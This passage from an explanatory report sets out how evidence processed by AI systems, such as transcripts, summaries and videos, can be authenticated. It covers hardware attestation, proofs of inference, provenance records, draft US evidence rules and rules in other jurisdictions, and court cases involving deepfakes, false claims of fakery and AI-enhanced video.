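A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes its code and configuration and signs a report containing the hash, using a key that the chip maker has certified. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the report also includes a fresh value from the person checking, so that nobody can reuse an old report. Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the checker needs a report from the GPU as well.

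The hash covers only the program's state when it starts. To tie the report to statement 212, the program would also have to hash the model's files, the prompt and the output, and have the protected hardware sign those hashes.

This protection now causes little loss of speed. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100 GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of about 1% to 3% on the newer B200 when they configured the software well, and 30% to 40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and their figures exclude the time needed for attestation and for starting the protected machine.

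Physical access is the main weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker extracts secrets with a device placed between a computer's memory modules and their slots. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting to the properties of AI models, does not claim to protect against physical attacks. Investigators have physical access to a server in their own office, so an attestation from it is less persuasive than one from a guarded data centre to an opponent who suspects them of cheating.

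### Proofs that a model produced an output

A *proof of inference* lets someone check an output without trusting the hardware or rerunning the model. The party running the model first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that ties the party to one set of model parameters. The party's software then runs the model using whole numbers and expresses each step as an equation.

Checking every equation would take as long as running the model, so the proof relies on random challenges. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a method called *sumcheck* for checking large sums, which make up most of a model's work. To check a sum of about a billion terms, the verifier sends random numbers in 30 short rounds, and each round halves the length of the sum left to check. The prover's answers must be consistent across all the rounds, which is almost impossible if the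 prover started with a false total. In practice, software can derive the random numbers by hashing the proof so far, which means the prover and verifier don't have to be online at the same time.

Proofs have recently become practical for large models. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved whole answers, but from much smaller models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds. It also gives figures for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

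| System | Parameters in the model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One A100 GPU | 2.6 |
| DeepProve | 270 million | CPU server | 1.4 |
| Sable | 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 44 |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | One H100 GPU | 111 |

The last two rows measure different things. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, while FlashProve's default proof covers only the one token that follows a 1,024-token window.

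Proving a run with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself, and Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. If each of the 400 statements took one request of that length, proving all 400 runs would cost about $26 and occupy one GPU for ten hours. The proofs would take up about 53 gigabytes. Checking each proof takes 19 seconds on one CPU core.

An opponent with the right hardware could rerun the same open model for far less, so a proof is most useful to someone who lacks that hardware or has to check the output years later. Sable is also unsuitable for a secret model because its proofs reveal some information about the model's parameters, which FlashProve keeps hidden.

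Working in whole numbers changes the model slightly. In Solberg's main test, the provable version's first choice of token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The proof does not cover the original, so the team would have to write its report with the provable version.

Song's FlashProve-Next checks random samples of a commercial server's computation. At its default settings, a provider could get nearly half of the computation in every reply wrong and still pass. Stricter settings can lower that limit, but the proof then requires more computation.

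A valid proof also does not show that the model was a good one. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider could choose parameters that make a nominally huge model behave like a much smaller one, and the proof would still pass. With an open model, anyone can rule this out by recomputing the commitment from the published files. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) points out that a model can also correctly compute a false answer. For example, a proof for statement 212 would show that the model had generated the false sentence from an outdated transcript.

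### Carrying the record from one program to another

The transcription software, the summarizing model and the team's editor may each keep a log in a different format. PROV, a vocabulary that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, gives them a common way to describe what happened. It has terms for *entities*, such as files and sentences, *activities*, such as a model run, and *agents*, such as people and organizations. Part of the history of statement 212 would look like this:

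| From | PROV relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Summary run | used | Transcript beginning 3fa1 |
| Draft sentence | wasGeneratedBy | Summary run |
| Summary run | wasAssociatedWith | The analyst |
| Statement 212 | wasDerivedFrom | Draft sentence |
| Statement 212 | wasAttributedTo | The investigator |

Software can follow these links from the outdated transcript to every statement that depends on it. PROV has no standard terms for a model's temperature or batch size, so the team must add its own and explain them. Anyone can write a false PROV record, so the team should sign and timestamp the record and put its hash in the signed PDF of the report so that nobody can later swap in a different one.

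C2PA credentials can carry similar information in a PDF or an Office document, but plain text has no obvious place for them. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists three methods from version 2.4 of the standard for adding them to text: invisible characters, a marked block of comments and a tag in a web page. The comment method also works for WebVTT caption files, according to Docs.rs' *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1*. WebVTT could suit transcripts because each caption has a start and end time.

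The invisible characters can survive copying and pasting, but not retyping. The team's own software for finding hidden instructions to AI models may also flag or delete them. C2PA's guidance allows the manifest to be stored in a separate repository, which avoids this problem but leaves the text without a visible link to its history. Young and colleagues write that watermark detection gets worse on short text, and that paraphrasing can defeat every method of watermarking text.

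### When the log contains secrets

A complete log may contain a frightened witness's name, instructions to the model that reveal a lawyer's private theory of the case, and a provider's trade secrets. Sending interviews to a hosted model also exposes them to another company, which is a good reason to run a model locally.

The team can protect much of this by disclosing hashes first and contents later. At the start of the case, it gives the opponent a hash of every log entry. If the parties dispute statement 212, the judge can order the team to show the log entry for it to the opponent's expert alone. The expert hashes the entry and compares the result with the original hash to confirm that the team has not rewritten the entry since the case began.

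Plain hashes can reveal short entries. If an entry contains only the name of a witness from a town of 20,000 residents, the opponent can hash every resident's name in well under a second and look for a match. The team should add a long random value to each entry before hashing it, and reveal that value only when it reveals the entry.

An opponent can't challenge an entry without seeing it, so the judge has to be willing to order disclosure when there is a good reason. Privacy law may also require the team to delete personal information, leaving only the hash.

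Trusted execution environments can help when a provider wants to keep its model secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues) proposes running tests inside one, so that a provider and an auditor who distrust each other can each keep their material confidential. An opponent could test a provider's transcription model on the disputed interviews in the same way, without receiving the model. The provider would have to agree or be under a court order, and a court may have little power over a company in another country.

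## Meeting the rules of courts and tribunals

By this stage the warehouse team can show where each item came from and what its AI systems did to it. Courts differ on how much of this a party must prove before a judge or jury may consider an item. The team doesn't yet know which country's courts will hear the case, so it has to prepare for several.

### The low threshold in American courts

Under Rule 901(a) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item must produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party claims. If the item is a warehouse video, for example, the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that it is probably genuine. The jury then decides for itself whether the video is genuine.

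Suppose the judge has heard all the evidence and thinks there is a 30% chance that the video is genuine. A reasonable juror who trusted the bystander might put it at 60%, so the video passes Rule 901(a). The judge could still exclude it under Rule 403 if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighed its value as evidence.

Rule 901(b) gives examples of evidence that is enough to authenticate an item. Someone who saw an explosion can testify that a video shows it, or the party offering the video can point to distinctive details and surrounding circumstances. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a machine's output with evidence that describes the process and shows that it produces an accurate result.

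Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) presents a forthcoming article that challenges this division of labour. The article argues that the rules rest on an unstated premise that judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. Relying on that premise is a serious problem if the jury has only the video, but it matters less if the proponent also has the original file and a second recording from another street, because then nobody has to spot a fake by eye.

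### What a certificate proves

Rules 902(13) and 902(14), in force since December 2017, let a qualified person's written certificate replace live testimony about authenticity. The proponent must give the other side written notice before the trial and let it inspect both the record and the certificate.

Rule 902(14) covers copied data. An examiner might hash the video on the bystander's phone, hash the copy on the team's drive, and certify that the hash values match. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated, such as the agent's log of its captures. The agent can't sign a certificate or answer questions about it, so the person who set up and tested the recording software would have to sign.

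| Rule | Item | What the certificate establishes | What the opponent can still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 902(14) | The team's copy of the video | The copy matches the file on the phone | Whether the file shows this explosion |
| 902(13) | The machine transcript of interview 7 | The transcription system produced this text | Whether witness 7 spoke those words |

The official note to Rule 902(13) preserves the opponent's right to object that the information is unreliable, even though the rule requires a system that "produces an accurate result", which seems to cover reliability. Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the threshold for authenticity is much lower than the threshold for reliability, so output that meets the first may fail the second.

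The transcript of interview 7 reads "I did see the truck leave", but the witness said the opposite. An analyst could still truthfully certify that the team's software produced that transcript and that the software had worked well in testing.

A certificate also does not exempt evidence from the rule against *hearsay*. American courts generally exclude a statement made outside the trial if a party offers it to prove that the statement is true. Even with an authentic recording and a perfect transcript, witness 7 would therefore have to testify to prove where the truck was, unless an exception applied. In a criminal case, the defendant may also have a constitutional right to confront that witness.

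The team's report needs a different rule, Rule 1006, which lets a party use a summary to prove the contents of records too voluminous to examine conveniently in court, provided the other side can inspect the originals or duplicates. Source spans make that inspection practical. But the rule doesn't turn the summary's conclusions into evidence, so a sentence about who blew up the warehouse would need its own support.

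### Draft Rule 707: AI output without an expert

Rule 702 already requires a party that calls an expert witness to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. If the expert used AI, the judge examines that use too.

The gap appears when nobody calls an expert. Suppose an investigator gives the warehouse video to a model, which concludes that the camera was on a particular street. A human analyst offering that opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702, but it's unclear whether an investigator who only typed a question and printed the answer would. Furman gives the example of facial recognition, with a witness who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

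Draft Rule 707, as the committee revised it in May 2026, would apply Rule 702's requirements to such output. The proponent would have to give reasonable notice and would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof instead of an expert, such as convincing validation tests. Facts that nobody can reasonably dispute would be exempt. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, gave distances from Google Maps as an example.

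The draft's explanatory note lists what a judge would usually consider. The team can keep records covering most of these points from the start.

| What the judge would consider | What the warehouse team could offer |
|---|---|
| Whether the training data represents the people in the case | Error rates for speakers with the witnesses' accents |
| Whether tests took place in similar conditions | Hand-checked segments from the same interviews |
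| What the system records and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce its output | The processing log, the model's files and an exact rerun |
| Whether independent evaluators and the opponent have access | An open-weight model and any outside tests |
| Whether the opponent knows how and why the process works | The full instructions, the settings and an expert's explanation |

The second row would rule out the common vendors' shortcut of citing a low word error rate from a public leaderboard. Systems do far worse on police radio, so a judge who followed the note would want an error rate for recordings like the ones in the case.

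The rule would cover only some software output. At the May meeting, the federal public defender Nicole Owens used the example of Cellebrite, a product that extracts data from phones. A plain copy of a phone's contents might need no expert, but if somebody then uses an AI tool to infer from the messages who the key contacts are, that inference is expert work. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, agreed, and pointed out that a judge could currently admit such inferences through an ordinary witness with no Rule 702 scrutiny.

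A harder problem is that often nobody can explain how a large model reached a particular answer. The draft note advises judges that in most such cases the proponent will have failed to show reliability. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) had said the proponent could still show reliability with evidence of how the machine was trained and of validation studies that found a low error rate. The May version keeps this option but adds that an expert must explain the training.

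Even after a model's output is admitted as evidence, jurors can't watch the model being cross-examined. The note therefore suggests that judges warn them not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. The opponent could also challenge the output with other data, or with contradictory earlier answers from the same system. A log of every run, including discarded ones, would supply those answers.

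### Draft Rule 901(c): claims that an item is a deepfake

The second draft concerns evidence that a party presents as genuine and an opponent calls AI-generated. It would work in two steps.

| What the opponent does | What the proponent must then show |
|---|---|
| Says the video could be a deepfake, with no evidence | Enough for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, as now |
| Presents enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it | That it is more likely than not genuine, to the judge's own satisfaction |

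The draft rule and its note both place the second burden on the proponent. One sentence in the deepfake section of Furman's report mistakenly places it on the opponent.

In the earlier example, where the judge put the chance that the video was genuine at 30%, the second step would keep the video from the jury. If the warehouse's owner showed that a weather station recorded heavy rain at 14:00, while the video shows dry streets, the team would have to persuade the judge that the video is genuine. A neighbour who recognized the street would satisfy the present rule, but according to the draft note, such a witness will not ordinarily be enough at this step, because people can sincerely believe that a deepfake is genuine. That reason is weaker for the bystander who says "I filmed this", especially if the original file is still on the phone.

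The draft doesn't mention deepfake detectors, so judges would have to decide whether a detector's flag is enough to trigger the second step. As the earlier example of 1,000 clips showed, a clip flagged by even a good detector can still be more likely real than fake if fakes are rare. An opponent who relies on a detector should therefore bring other evidence against the clip.

A lawyer could still challenge an admitted video in front of the jury. Furman compared this to a disputed confession, which a judge may admit even though the defendant may still tell the jury it was coerced. The draft's answer to the liar's dividend is that the lawyer couldn't argue that nobody can believe any video nowadays. According to the note, judges can already exclude evidence offered for that general point under Rule 403 and stop lawyers from arguing it without a foundation.

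### Whether American courts need the new rules

The US Department of Justice opposes Rule 707. In a letter posted in February, the department warned that the rule "is likely to create problems where few problems currently exist", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The same article reports that civil and criminal litigators disagree and say judges already accept AI evidence at face value. Owens told the committee that federal defenders are seeing such evidence now.

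Other critics share the rule's aim but expect it to backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the version then open for comment would encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. Several commenters feared that it would let parties avoid using expert witnesses. The May revision addresses much of this criticism by normally requiring an expert. Of the 59 written comments on the original version, 3 supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

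The wording is also disputed. According to testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) packet, Rule 702 is written in the vocabulary of human experts, and judges shouldn't each have to translate it for models and algorithms. Capra replied that separate standards would be worse, because an expert who relied on AI would face one test for the testimony and another for the software. He has a point, and the considerations listed in the draft note already put much of the rule's vocabulary into terms that fit AI.

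One reason to wait on Rule 901(c) is that hardly any of the federal trial judges surveyed reported a deepfake challenge. One committee member noted that courts have long dealt with forgeries and that submitting a fake is a crime. Elizabeth Shapiro, the Justice Department's representative, feared that a special rule would invite more claims of fakery, delay trials and force prosecutors to hire experts routinely.

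Furman accepted that courts have coped with forgeries but argued for treating deepfakes differently because they are easy to make and hard to detect, and because jurors find it difficult to disregard a recording of a person doing something. Capra added that under the present rule, the party offering a video can answer a credible claim that it is a deepfake with a witness who merely recognizes the people in it.

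Shapiro also asked how an opponent could produce evidence of fabrication if good deepfakes are undetectable. Capra answered that the circumstances might reveal a fake, such as the device it came from or its place among other, genuine files. But the opponent often has neither the device nor the other files. A defendant who is shown only a reposted clip can't examine where it came from, and may have no money for an expert. Rule 901(c) would be much fairer if the opponent could get the original file before having to produce evidence of fabrication.

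The opposite worry is that the first step would be too easy to meet. Furman suggested that a defendant might meet it by swearing that he was not the person in the video. Capra thought a judge would have to find that sworn statement sufficient, but that a bare claim would not be enough. The draft leaves individual judges to decide what is sufficient, and their decisions could determine how often the higher standard applies.

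The committee didn't put either draft out for public comment in May, choosing first to hear from technical experts and litigators at its autumn meeting. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice described the purpose as finding out whether the rules are necessary and, if so, how to keep them workable for litigants and companies.

At that meeting, on 15 October 2026, OpenAI and Meta both warned that deepfakes could cause difficulty for American courts, and OpenAI said courts may have no reliable way to spot them, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). That supports Capra's case for a stricter test, but also Shapiro's objection that opponents would struggle to trigger it.

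Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Even if the project were revived quickly, the rules would take years to come into effect. Furman told the committee in May that if it published Rule 901(c) that summer, the rule could not take effect before December 2028. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put Rule 707 more than three years away at the earliest. Parties in American courts therefore still work under the existing rules, but they can use the drafts to anticipate what a sceptical judge may ask.

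### The International Criminal Court admits first and weighs later

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has no jury to protect from misleading evidence. Under Article 69(4) of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, judges may consider an item's value as proof and any prejudice to a fair trial when deciding whether to admit it. Rule 63 of the court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence lets them assess all evidence freely and bars them from making corroboration a legal requirement.

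Trial judges have often let the parties submit most items of evidence and decided how much weight to give each one only when they reached their judgment. The court's Appeals Chamber accepted this approach in 2018. But Article 69(7) excludes evidence obtained by violating the Statute or internationally recognized human rights if the violation casts substantial doubt on the evidence's reliability or if admitting it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings.

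A strict rule could exclude a genuine video for lack of a complete custody record, while ICC judges can admit it and compare it with satellite images and witness testimony. This flexibility suits footage of atrocities, which may have passed through several messaging apps and lost its metadata. But it mainly disadvantages the party contesting the evidence. If the judges postpone their assessment of 500 videos, the defence may not learn until the judgment which five mattered, so it has to prepare to challenge them all.

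The ICC is flexible about admitting evidence, but its electronic court protocol requires parties to submit digital items with standard metadata, including the source and the chain of custody in date order. The warehouse team would do well to supply more than the protocol requires, since the court may admit an item with a weak history and then give it no weight.

### The English presumption that computers work

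Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. In criminal cases, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require the party relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission recommended abolishing this requirement in 1997, and Parliament did so in 1999. Courts then went back to the older presumption that mechanical instruments were working properly, and applied it to computers.

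The presumption that a computer was working properly saves time when nobody seriously doubts a cash machine's records. It works badly when the party relying on the computer holds the evidence of a fault. As the Post Office's Horizon prosecutions showed, a person accused on the basis of an accounting system's records can't point to a bug that only the system's owner knows about. The Ministry of Justice opened a review with a call for evidence that ran from January to April 2025. The ministry distinguished evidence generated by software from routine digital material such as text messages and social media posts.

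The presumption is even less helpful for AI, because "working properly" has no clear meaning for a system that is expected to make mistakes. A transcription model that gets one word in 20 wrong may be performing exactly as its developer intended. Presuming that it was in good order would not help the court decide whether witness 7 said "did" or "didn't". It would be more useful to ask how often this system makes this kind of error on this kind of recording, which is close to the test that draft Rule 707 would set.

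Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if the accuracy of a machine-generated statement depends on information from a person, a party relying on the statement in an English criminal case must prove that the information was accurate. A model's summary of an interview depends on what the witness said, so a party couldn't present it as an impartial reading from an instrument.

### India's certificate with hash values

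India requires much more paperwork. Under section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the evidence law that took effect in July 2024, a party that offers a copy or printout of an electronic record must submit a certificate with it each time. Both a person in charge of the device or the relevant activities and an expert must sign the certificate.

The form is in a schedule to the Act. The first signatory identifies the device by details such as its make, model and serial number, and states that the device was working properly or that any fault did not affect the record. Both signatories give the record's hash and the algorithm that produced it, and attach a hash report.

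Unlike the American certificate, India's requires a hash and involves an expert at the start. Neither certificate can show that the video is genuine, and one made in the week of the trial needs an older hash or timestamp to support it.

The form offers tick boxes for SHA-256, SHA-1 and MD5, and a space for other accepted standards. The team should choose SHA-256. Researchers can make two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, and can do this even more easily with MD5, so an opponent could argue that an MD5 match does not rule out substitution.

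### Canada's guidance on claims of fakery

The Canadian Judicial Council instead issued guidance in October 2026 on how judges can apply existing law. Lee notes that the guidance is not binding and creates no new law. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) describes it as an update to help federally appointed judges deal with AI tools and deepfakes.

Much like the American rule, section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act requires only evidence capable of supporting a finding that an electronic document is what a party claims it is. Section 31.3 adds a presumption that an electronic records system was sound if there is evidence that the computer was operating properly at the time. The Council's warning against treating routine operation as proof of authenticity is therefore important.

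Unlike draft Rule 901(c), the guidance doesn't set a formal threshold for a claim of fakery. Lee reports that, under the guidance, judges should not accept such a claim merely because the technology exists, or dismiss it out of hand. They should use the rest of the evidence to decide how to handle it, without speculating. This makes it easier for a poor defendant to challenge evidence than the American draft would, since a judge can take a reasonable doubt seriously before the defendant has assembled proof. It also makes outcomes harder to predict, because two judges may react differently to the same weakly supported claim.

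Under the guidance, anyone who adopts an AI-assisted document should also be able to say which of its facts they know personally, so an investigator who can't do this for statement 212 shouldn't vouch for it.

### Witness statements and AI drafting

In English civil trials, a witness usually gives their main evidence in a written statement, then confirms it in court. Lawyers have long been suspected of polishing these statements too much. Under the general rule, a statement should be in the witness's own words if practicable. In the Business and Property Courts, which hear large commercial cases, the witness must also confirm that a trial statement sets out only their own knowledge and recollection, in their own words. A lawyer there must also certify that the statement follows the rules.

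The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has proposed that trial witness statements carry a declaration that AI did not generate their content. A judge can test a legal argument even if a lawyer drafted it with AI, but a witness statement is valuable only because it records what one person remembers. If a model changes "I think it was white" to "I saw a white truck", it has changed the evidence, even if the witness reads and signs the new version.

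A declaration about the use of AI would give the witness and the lawyer a reason to stop and check, and a false declaration could be challenged in cross-examination. It would not stop someone from lying, and no detector could reliably expose the lie. The word "generate" is also difficult to apply. Dictation software produces every word on the page, although the witness composed them. A tool that corrects grammar is somewhere in between, and even a grammatical correction can change the meaning of a sentence such as "I didn't see nothing".

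Teams would avoid most of these arguments by recording the witness, having a person check the transcript against the audio, and using the witness's own phrases in the statement. If they also keep the recording, the opponent can compare it with the statement. If AI drafted an investigator's statement from the team's report, the investigator should start again from their own notes, because deleting the software's phrases won't restore what they remembered before reading the draft.

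### A file for the warehouse case

The strictest demands come from different places, and some are only proposals. A file that met them all might contain the following.

| Part of the file | Contents | Strictest source of the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Source and custody | The bystander's original file, the team's evidentiary copy, and a dated list of everyone who held either | ICC protocol |
| Hash certificate | Device details, SHA-256 values and a hash report, signed by the person in charge and an expert | India's section 63 |
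| Proof of authenticity | The bystander's testimony, the checks on place and time, and an independent recording | Draft Rule 901(c), second step |
| Proof that the AI was reliable | An expert's report, error rates on the team's own interviews, the full processing log and the model's files | Draft Rule 707 |
| Known faults | Failed captures, corrected transcripts, discarded runs and every detector result | A challenge to the English presumption |
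| Witness statements | The recording, the witness's own words and a declaration about AI | The Civil Justice Council's proposal |
| Notice | Early disclosure of the certificates, the AI evidence and the material needed to test them | Rule 902 and both American drafts |

The team should keep the proof of authenticity separate from the hash certificate. If they put everything into one folder labelled "verified", a judge may take a matching hash as evidence that the explosion happened at this warehouse on this date. The expert who signs the certificate should state what they compared and leave statements about the location to the analyst who checked it.

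Preparing a full file for each of the 10,000 captures would waste time. The team could begin with the items that identify who was responsible, and rely on its hash tree and logs to produce certificates for the others if a dispute arises. But it should first collect any information that could be lost by waiting. The bystander may replace the phone next month, a software supplier may delete its list of known errors, and an investigator who has read the AI's draft can no longer write down what they remembered before reading it.

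## What past disputes over digital evidence show

Courts have dealt with forged videos, false claims of forgery, misleading enhancements and faulty computer records. No single safeguard would have prevented all of these, and the worst documented damage came from records that nobody had forged.

### A forged witness in a housing case

In March 2025, the plaintiffs in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in a California state court, asked for judgment without a trial. Their exhibits included two videos of a woman they identified as Geri Haas, a witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski herself became suspicious because the woman's face hardly moved and the picture looped.

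eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reproduces much of her order. She compared the two videos with a third exhibit, which she accepted as a real recording of Haas. The accent, pauses and gestures were very different, and in the suspect videos the mouth didn't match the words. Another exhibit was a doorbell-camera photograph in which a man appeared in colour against a black-and-white background. On 9 September 2025, she found that the two videos were deepfakes and dismissed the case permanently.

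The judge's reasoning about the video's metadata was weaker. The plaintiff, Maridol Mendones, had blamed Haas for supplying the video, and its metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus as the recording device. The judge replied that Apple's AI features need a much newer phone. But anyone can make a video with an online AI service and attach whatever metadata they like. Berman, who writes about electronic evidence, quotes the judge as suspecting that somebody had added metadata to the files later. Comparing the video with the real recording gave much better evidence because it didn't depend on the metadata.

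Berman compares this reasoning to *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, an earlier case about a harassing text message. An expert showed that the plaintiff's iPhone 5 could not have displayed an emoji in the message. The phone's limits did matter in that case because the plaintiff claimed the image of the message showed what had appeared on that phone.

Hashing the Mendones videos early would have made later changes detectable, but neither a hash nor a missing content credential would have shown that the videos were fake. The most useful check would have been to question Haas in court and examine the original file. Mendones had told the judge that some of the people in the suspect exhibits were dead or unreachable.

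Access to audio files helped expose a fake recording in a reported British custody dispute. In 2019, a mother offered a recording in which the father seemed violent and aggressive. According to Counsel's *Deepfakes in the courts*, his lawyer obtained the files, and forensic experts then found that she had faked the recording with help from online forums.

Kolakowski had no such help. The videos were crude enough for her to catch by eye, but she remained suspicious of other exhibits and wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. She also decided against excluding only the proven fakes, since the court and the opponent might miss others. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* reports that the case may be one of the first documented in which a deepfake was offered as genuine evidence, "or at least one that was caught".

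### Genuine footage that somebody called fake

In *R v Medow*, an Ontario court tried a man for impersonating, obstructing and injuring a police officer. The officer's body camera and car camera recorded the whole encounter. The accused suggested that somebody had altered or even deepfaked the footage as part of a police conspiracy to frame him, according to the Canadian Technology Law Association's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026).

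Justice Brock Jones accepted without formal proof that realistic deepfakes are widespread, but he declined to infer from this that anyone had altered this video to incriminate the accused. Merminod, Dingle and Nickerson (2026), in *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI*, report that he also warned courts not to let the hearing on authenticity become meaningless as fakes improve.

Signed recordings would have helped only if the police could not control the signing. Someone who believes that the police framed him has little reason to trust a key on a police server. A trusted timestamp issued by an outside service minutes after the traffic stop would be harder to dismiss, because a conspirator would have had very little time to alter two recordings consistently.

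An unsupported claim that evidence was faked did more damage in *Lee v. City of Troy*, a case that did not involve AI. In March 2018, a barbershop's security camera filmed police in Troy, New York, arresting Lamont Lee, who later sued them for excessive force. At the trial in 2021, each side played its own copy of the footage. An officer drove his knee down on Lee three times in Lee's copy but only twice in the police copy.

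In *Lee et al v. The City of Troy et al* (2021), a case in federal court in New York, Lee's side and the police had conflicting videos. They had known about the conflict for 11 days, but told Judge David Hurd only about half an hour before the trial. The police's lawyer told the jury that Lee's side had "manufactured" its video, and called the police copy the "official" one. The jury found for the police. Hurd counted nine such statements, found no support for them and ordered a new trial. He also took into account a remark that Lee had come from New York City to win $3 million.

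The police copy consisted of two clips, with less than a second missing between them. The position of Lee's hat was a clue to the gap. At the end of the first clip, the hat lay beside the officer's knee. At the start of the second, it was at least a foot away and still rolling. In Lee's copy, the officer's foot knocked the hat there during the extra knee strike.

Witnesses did not explain where the copies had come from until a hearing before the second trial. The court described the copies' history in *Lee et al v. The City of Troy et al* (2022).

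| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | The barbershop's co-owner streamed the footage to her phone and recorded it there. A call interrupted her, so she rewound about 15 seconds and made a second clip that overlapped the first |
| 6 March 2018 | A police technician made a copy on his third attempt. About an hour after he left, the co-owner found that the system had lost the previous 30 days of footage |
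| 21 March 2018 | An investigator for Lee's criminal defence took the clips from the co-owner's phone |
| August 2018 | The clips reached Lee's new lawyers, who later joined them and removed the overlap |

The police now agreed that Lee's copy was fair and accurate. The judge still called admitting it a fairly close decision, because Lee's lawyers had joined the clips and nobody had testified about when they did so. He found the police technician credible, and Lee did not accuse the police of fabricating their copy or deliberately destroying the original.

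If the technician had hashed the police copy on 6 March, the hash would have matched at the trial even though the copy was missing the crucial second. Lee's lawyers could have answered the claim that they added a knee strike with a hash of the co-owner's two clips taken on 4 March, or with the unjoined clips and a note of where they had cut them. The camera's owner, who had made her own copy before either side asked for one, settled the dispute with her testimony.

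### When an uncertain history keeps a video out

In *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)* (2026), New York's highest court voted four to three to exclude videos that appeared to show a man sexually abusing his partner's teenage daughter, even though nobody had alleged a deepfake at the original hearing. The FBI had found the videos on the computer of someone who said he had hacked into a security camera and saved parts of what he saw. The clips were found about two and a half years after they were stolen.

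The family court had relied on an FBI agent and a state investigator, and the hacker never testified. When a lawyer asked the agent whether he had noticed any sign of tampering, he answered "No." The investigator recognized the living room, and the mother had identified her daughter and the man in still images. The girl denied that anyone had abused her, but the family court did not find her denials persuasive.

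The majority held that matching the room in the videos to a real room could not establish what had happened there, particularly now that forgers can build fakes from real places and people. Nobody had asked the FBI agent whether he had examined the files for tampering or was trained to do so. The dissenting judges objected that there was no evidence of fabrication and warned that the decision would let abusers escape accountability. In his commentary *A new wrinkle in video authentication in New York*, retired judge Dollinger (2026) writes that the decision apparently sets a new rule for identifying videos.

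The majority was right about the living room, for the same reason that exact coordinates couldn't settle the dispute over the Borhan Street video. But its decision could have kept out genuine evidence of serious abuse. The county might have avoided this by having a qualified examiner study the files and the hacker's computer. Police had also seized the man's cameras and computers, yet the county offered no evidence from them. An FBI hash would have shown that the files hadn't changed after the seizure, but the doubt was about the years before it.

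### An enhanced video with invented detail

Joshua Puloka stood trial in Washington state for shooting three people dead outside a bar in 2021. A bystander had filmed the shooting on a phone, and the unaltered ten-second video was already in evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*. Puloka claimed self-defence, and his lawyers also wanted to show the jury a version that a videographer had sharpened with a commercial AI tool from Topaz Labs.

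According to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*, the videographer who gave expert evidence had no forensic training and did not know what videos the tool's developers had used to train it. The prosecution's forensic analyst testified that the tool had added about 16 times as many pixels as the original frames contained and changed the shapes and colours of objects.

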